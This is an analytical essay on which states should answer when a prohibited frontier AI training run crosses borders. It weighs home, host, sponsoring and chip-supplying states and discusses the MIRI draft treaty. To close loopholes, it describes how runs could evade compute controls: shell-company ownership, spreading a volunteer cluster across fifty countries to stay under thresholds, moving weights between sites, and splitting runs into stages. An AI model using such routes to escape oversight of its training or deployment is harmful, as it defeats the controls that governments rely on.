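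Drafters could soften the rule by letting D share the responsibility if it proves who the developer was. Many countries have a similar rule for speeding, under which a car's registered keeper has to pay the fine or name the driver. D would then have a reason to collect ownership records before admitting a customer. It would also have a reason to accuse someone else, so the verifier should require contracts and payment records rather than just a name.

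#### The home state

A can do things D cannot, such as question and prosecute the executives. Its powers over a company can reach well beyond its borders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required Anthropic to have a licence to transfer its Mythos or Fable models to foreigners anywhere. Users abroad regained access to the more popular model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. The letter concerned finished models, but a government that can control those could also require its companies to report training abroad.

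In its strongest form, the rule would hold A responsible for every company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, including subsidiaries that the parent controls by contract. A's best defence would be that it required annual reports of all computing rented abroad and audited them, but the reports it received were forged. Rejecting that defence would be unfair to a government that did its job, but allowing it would require the verifier to judge A's regulation as well as the company's conduct.

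The greater difficulty is that the verifier must first identify the parent. Megaspeed's share register recorded it as owned in Singapore, but US officials suspected that its real customers were Chinese. If a developer can hide its ownership for a year, the verifier has no state to accuse during that year, even if inspectors are on site with the chips.

#### Every state with a substantial part

A joint rule should define "substantial" in numbers. The rule might cover any state that hosts at least a tenth of the computing, whose companies provide at least a tenth of the money or chips, or where at least a fifth of the technical staff work. A, C and D would be accountable, and so would E if enough of the researchers lived there. B would probably not be, because its subsidiary only passed on A's money.

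The MIRI draft applies a similar idea only to banned research. Article VIII forbids parties from helping such research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising" and other means, including providing chips. The commentary's example of a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second remotely operates chips in a third closely resembles the worked case. If Article IV had the same list, it would cover A for funding and supervising the run, B for procuring the computing, C for providing chips and D for hosting them.

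Copying the list would not be enough, because the clause forbids *parties* to help. The parties are states, and C's government leased no chips. According to the commentary, the aim is to make each state prohibit and prevent these activities, so a drafter should write that duty into the article.

Sharing responsibility can also weaken each state's reason to act. Suppose four states equally divide a $200 million penalty for a run that D could have prevented by spending $60 million on inspections. D would not spend $60 million to avoid a $50 million share, even though doing so would save the four states $140 million overall. The agreement could let claimants demand the full amount from any one state, as space law does with launching states. D would then risk owing the whole penalty, but claimants would tend to pursue whichever state was easiest to pressure, which might be E.

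#### A state that accepts responsibility in advance

Seabed miners already need a state to sponsor them. An AI agreement could require a similar certificate for any training run planned to exceed, say, 10^25 FLOP. The certificate would name the developer, the planned size and the state accountable for the run, and no data centre would be allowed to start the run without it. No state would sign a certificate for a forbidden run, so the run would have to start without one. D would then be in breach on the first day, and the verifier would not have to wait until day 72.

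A certificate also helps if the developer continues a lawful run past the limit. Under the general rules, a government that approved only the lawful part might escape responsibility for the excess, but a sponsor would have agreed to accept it.

The system of reports and approvals that Scher and colleagues propose comes close to this, but the report does not have to name an accountable state. Under their draft, each party must report runs by entities in its jurisdiction, so A, B and D might all have a duty to report the same run, and each might leave it to the others.

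A state could sell sponsorship, as some sell ship registrations, and sign certificates for a fee without supervising anyone. The agreement could prevent this by accepting certificates only from the home state of the developer's ultimate parent company, but a university in a country with no AI regulator might then have no eligible sponsor. Certificates also don't help when the developer and the host both ignore the requirement, so the agreement still needs a rule for runs without one.

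#### The states that supply the chips

Very few companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors used in them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" and points out that existing export controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If all these suppliers refused to sell to operators that hid their users, the cloud company in C would have to name its customer to get new chips.

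A cut-off would do little to stop the run in the worked case, because the 40,000 chips are already in D. At the failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, about 53 of them would need replacing in 108 days, so the developer would hardly notice the loss of spare parts. The threat matters much more to a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips than to one that needs only a single model.

Identification can also fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can hide who benefits, even though US licences for China now require sellers to document downstream users. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how TSMC-made chips reached the Chinese company Huawei despite the restrictions, and how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary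 chip designers to get round them.

The rule also requires the suppliers to judge everyone else. If A were the United States, it would have to cut off a data centre for serving an American developer. Taiwan, the most important manufacturer, is not a UN member and probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

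### Combining the rules

No single rule covers every case, but they can work in a fixed order:

1. Before a large run starts, the state of the ultimate parent accepts responsibility in writing.
2. If a run starts without that certificate, the host state answers for allowing it.
3. If the host or the verifier proves who controlled the developer, the home state answers as well.
4. Other states answer if they withhold records, or if they let their companies or residents continue after the verifier has warned them.

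In the worked case, D would be accountable immediately, and A would also become accountable once the parent's guarantee or the edited configuration file was discovered. B would have to hand over the subsidiary's papers, C the customer file, and E the researchers' testimony. None of the five states could end the inquiry by claiming that another was responsible.

D does get the blame under this order before anyone knows whether the developer deceived it. The first consequences for a host should therefore be easy to reverse, such as extra inspections and a pause in chip deliveries. Penalties that are hard to undo should wait until the verifier has examined what D did to prevent the run.

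### Hosts outside the agreement

If D never joined the agreement, the host rule does not make it accountable, because D has no duty to break. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China alone, without global enforcement, would probably hold off dangerous development for a couple of years before the next country caught up. States outside the agreement therefore matter even if none has a leading AI company today.

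Their draft would keep chips away from such states by applying a "presumption of denial" to sales outside the agreement, while normally allowing sales between members. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that members have no duty to enforce the ban against non-members, but must assist "reasonable measures" to do so, or at least not impede them. A non-member could still rent chips inside a member state, where inspectors would monitor the chips. According to the commentary, members could ban such rentals too.

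Member states keep their duties even if D does not join. If A and C are members, A can still answer for its developer, and the agreement could forbid C's companies to install chips in countries that admit no inspectors. The case is harder when the developer, chip owner and host all belong to non-members, because none of those states has a treaty duty to breach. Members can then rely only on trade restrictions, general duties to prevent cross-border harm, and force.

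As a last resort, Article XII of the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities if there is credible evidence that a member or non-member is trying to build superintelligence. Members promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but D has made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many states reject self-defence against a danger that is not imminent. The state that bombed D's data centre, rather than D, might therefore have to answer to a court.

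### Runs with no single developer

A volunteer network could leave the verifier with hundreds of hosts and no parent company. The Covenant-72B run, which anyone could join, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would have required advance approval for the run, since it used 48 times the reporting level and almost half the limit. But the draft also requires inspectors to be present at "the training facility", and such a network has no single facility.

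The draft defines a chip cluster broadly enough to help. A cluster counts if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, and machines count together if they are "networked to perform workloads together". A hundred volunteers with eight chips each would therefore form one cluster of 800 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 36 days at the speed assumed in the worked case. However, each state has to control only the clusters within its own jurisdiction. If the hundred machines are split evenly among fifty countries, each country has 16 chips, which does not exceed the threshold, and no state has jurisdiction over the whole cluster. The draft would also restrict research into decentralised training, but methods already published will remain available.

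Someone usually has more influence over these runs than the volunteers do. Investigators should look for whoever wrote the code, chose the amount of data, paid the participants or ran the server that combined their updates. If one organisation did most of this, its home state can be accountable for the run, as it would be for any other developer's.

A network could replace that organisation with automated rules, and then no single state could fairly answer for the whole run. The verifier could publish a notice identifying the run, and each state would then have to disconnect the participants on its territory. A state would answer for ignoring the notice, but not for volunteers who joined before it. This would protect a hobbyist who contributed eight chips without knowing the run's total size, but no state would answer for the computing done before the notice.

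### A developer that moves during a run

A developer can move the computing, the company or both during a run. When the computing moves, responsibility should move with the model's weights. Before loading a saved copy of the model, each new data centre would have to check the sponsor's certificate and a record of all the computing already used. A data centre that skipped this check would be responsible for the whole run, not just its own part.

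The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but no notice before anyone moves model weights. Its definition of a training run also doesn't specify whether compute used at successive sites is counted together. The draft's low thresholds make this ambiguity less serious. In the worked case, the developer would have to split the run into 15,000 stages to keep each one below the reporting level of 10^22 FLOP.

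A change of headquarters is harder to handle fairly. Suppose the parent company moves from state A to state B on day 30. If responsibility moves with it, the developer can choose whichever state supervises least, but if A remains responsible, it may have to answer for executives who have left the country. A workable compromise is that A stays responsible until B accepts the run in writing and can ask the host to suspend the job in the meantime, and that the run stops if B refuses.

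A government might also try to leave the agreement. MIRI notes that under the draft a state must give 12 months' notice, which is more than three times as long as the run in the worked case. A therefore could not escape responsibility for a run by leaving after it had started.

### Stopping the run or assigning blame

Some people would consider attribution secondary, because if a training run could produce a model that nobody can control, switching off the chips is urgent and a judgment five years later is of little use. The MIRI draft largely follows this reasoning. Any party that discovers a run above the limits must report it and halt it. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Protective actions end when the dangerous activity ends, whether or not anyone has established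 who was behind it.

Stopping prohibited runs, with no further penalty, may not give developers or governments enough reason to prevent the next one. Suppose a finished model is worth $1 billion to the developer, the whole run costs $208 million, and the verifier catches half of all such runs on day 60, when the developer has spent about $115 million. The expected profit is 0.5 × (1,000 − 208) − 0.5 × 115, or about $338 million, so the developer should try again. All these figures except the computing costs are invented, but on these assumptions the verifier would have to stop more than about 87 per cent of runs to deter the developer. A's government might gain tax revenue and a technological lead if a run succeeded, and would lose nothing if it failed.

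Scher and colleagues accept part of this reply. Their commentary calls deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They also favour gathering chips in a few monitored places because other states could disable them quickly, and a developer that expects to be stopped has less reason to start a prohibited run. This deterrent works only where the verifier can find and reach the chips, so elsewhere deterrence depends on governments that have something to lose.

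Assigning blame can make a run harder to stop, however. If D expects punishment for any run it finds, it may not report one that is already on day 80. An agreement could waive most of the penalty for a host that reports a run, halts it within a day and keeps the records. The records matter because the evidence needed to identify A is in the same building as the chips. A missile strike would destroy the scheduler logs and saved weights, and even a hurried shutdown could erase data in memory. Where time allows, inspectors should disconnect the chips and copy the storage before anyone dismantles the cluster.
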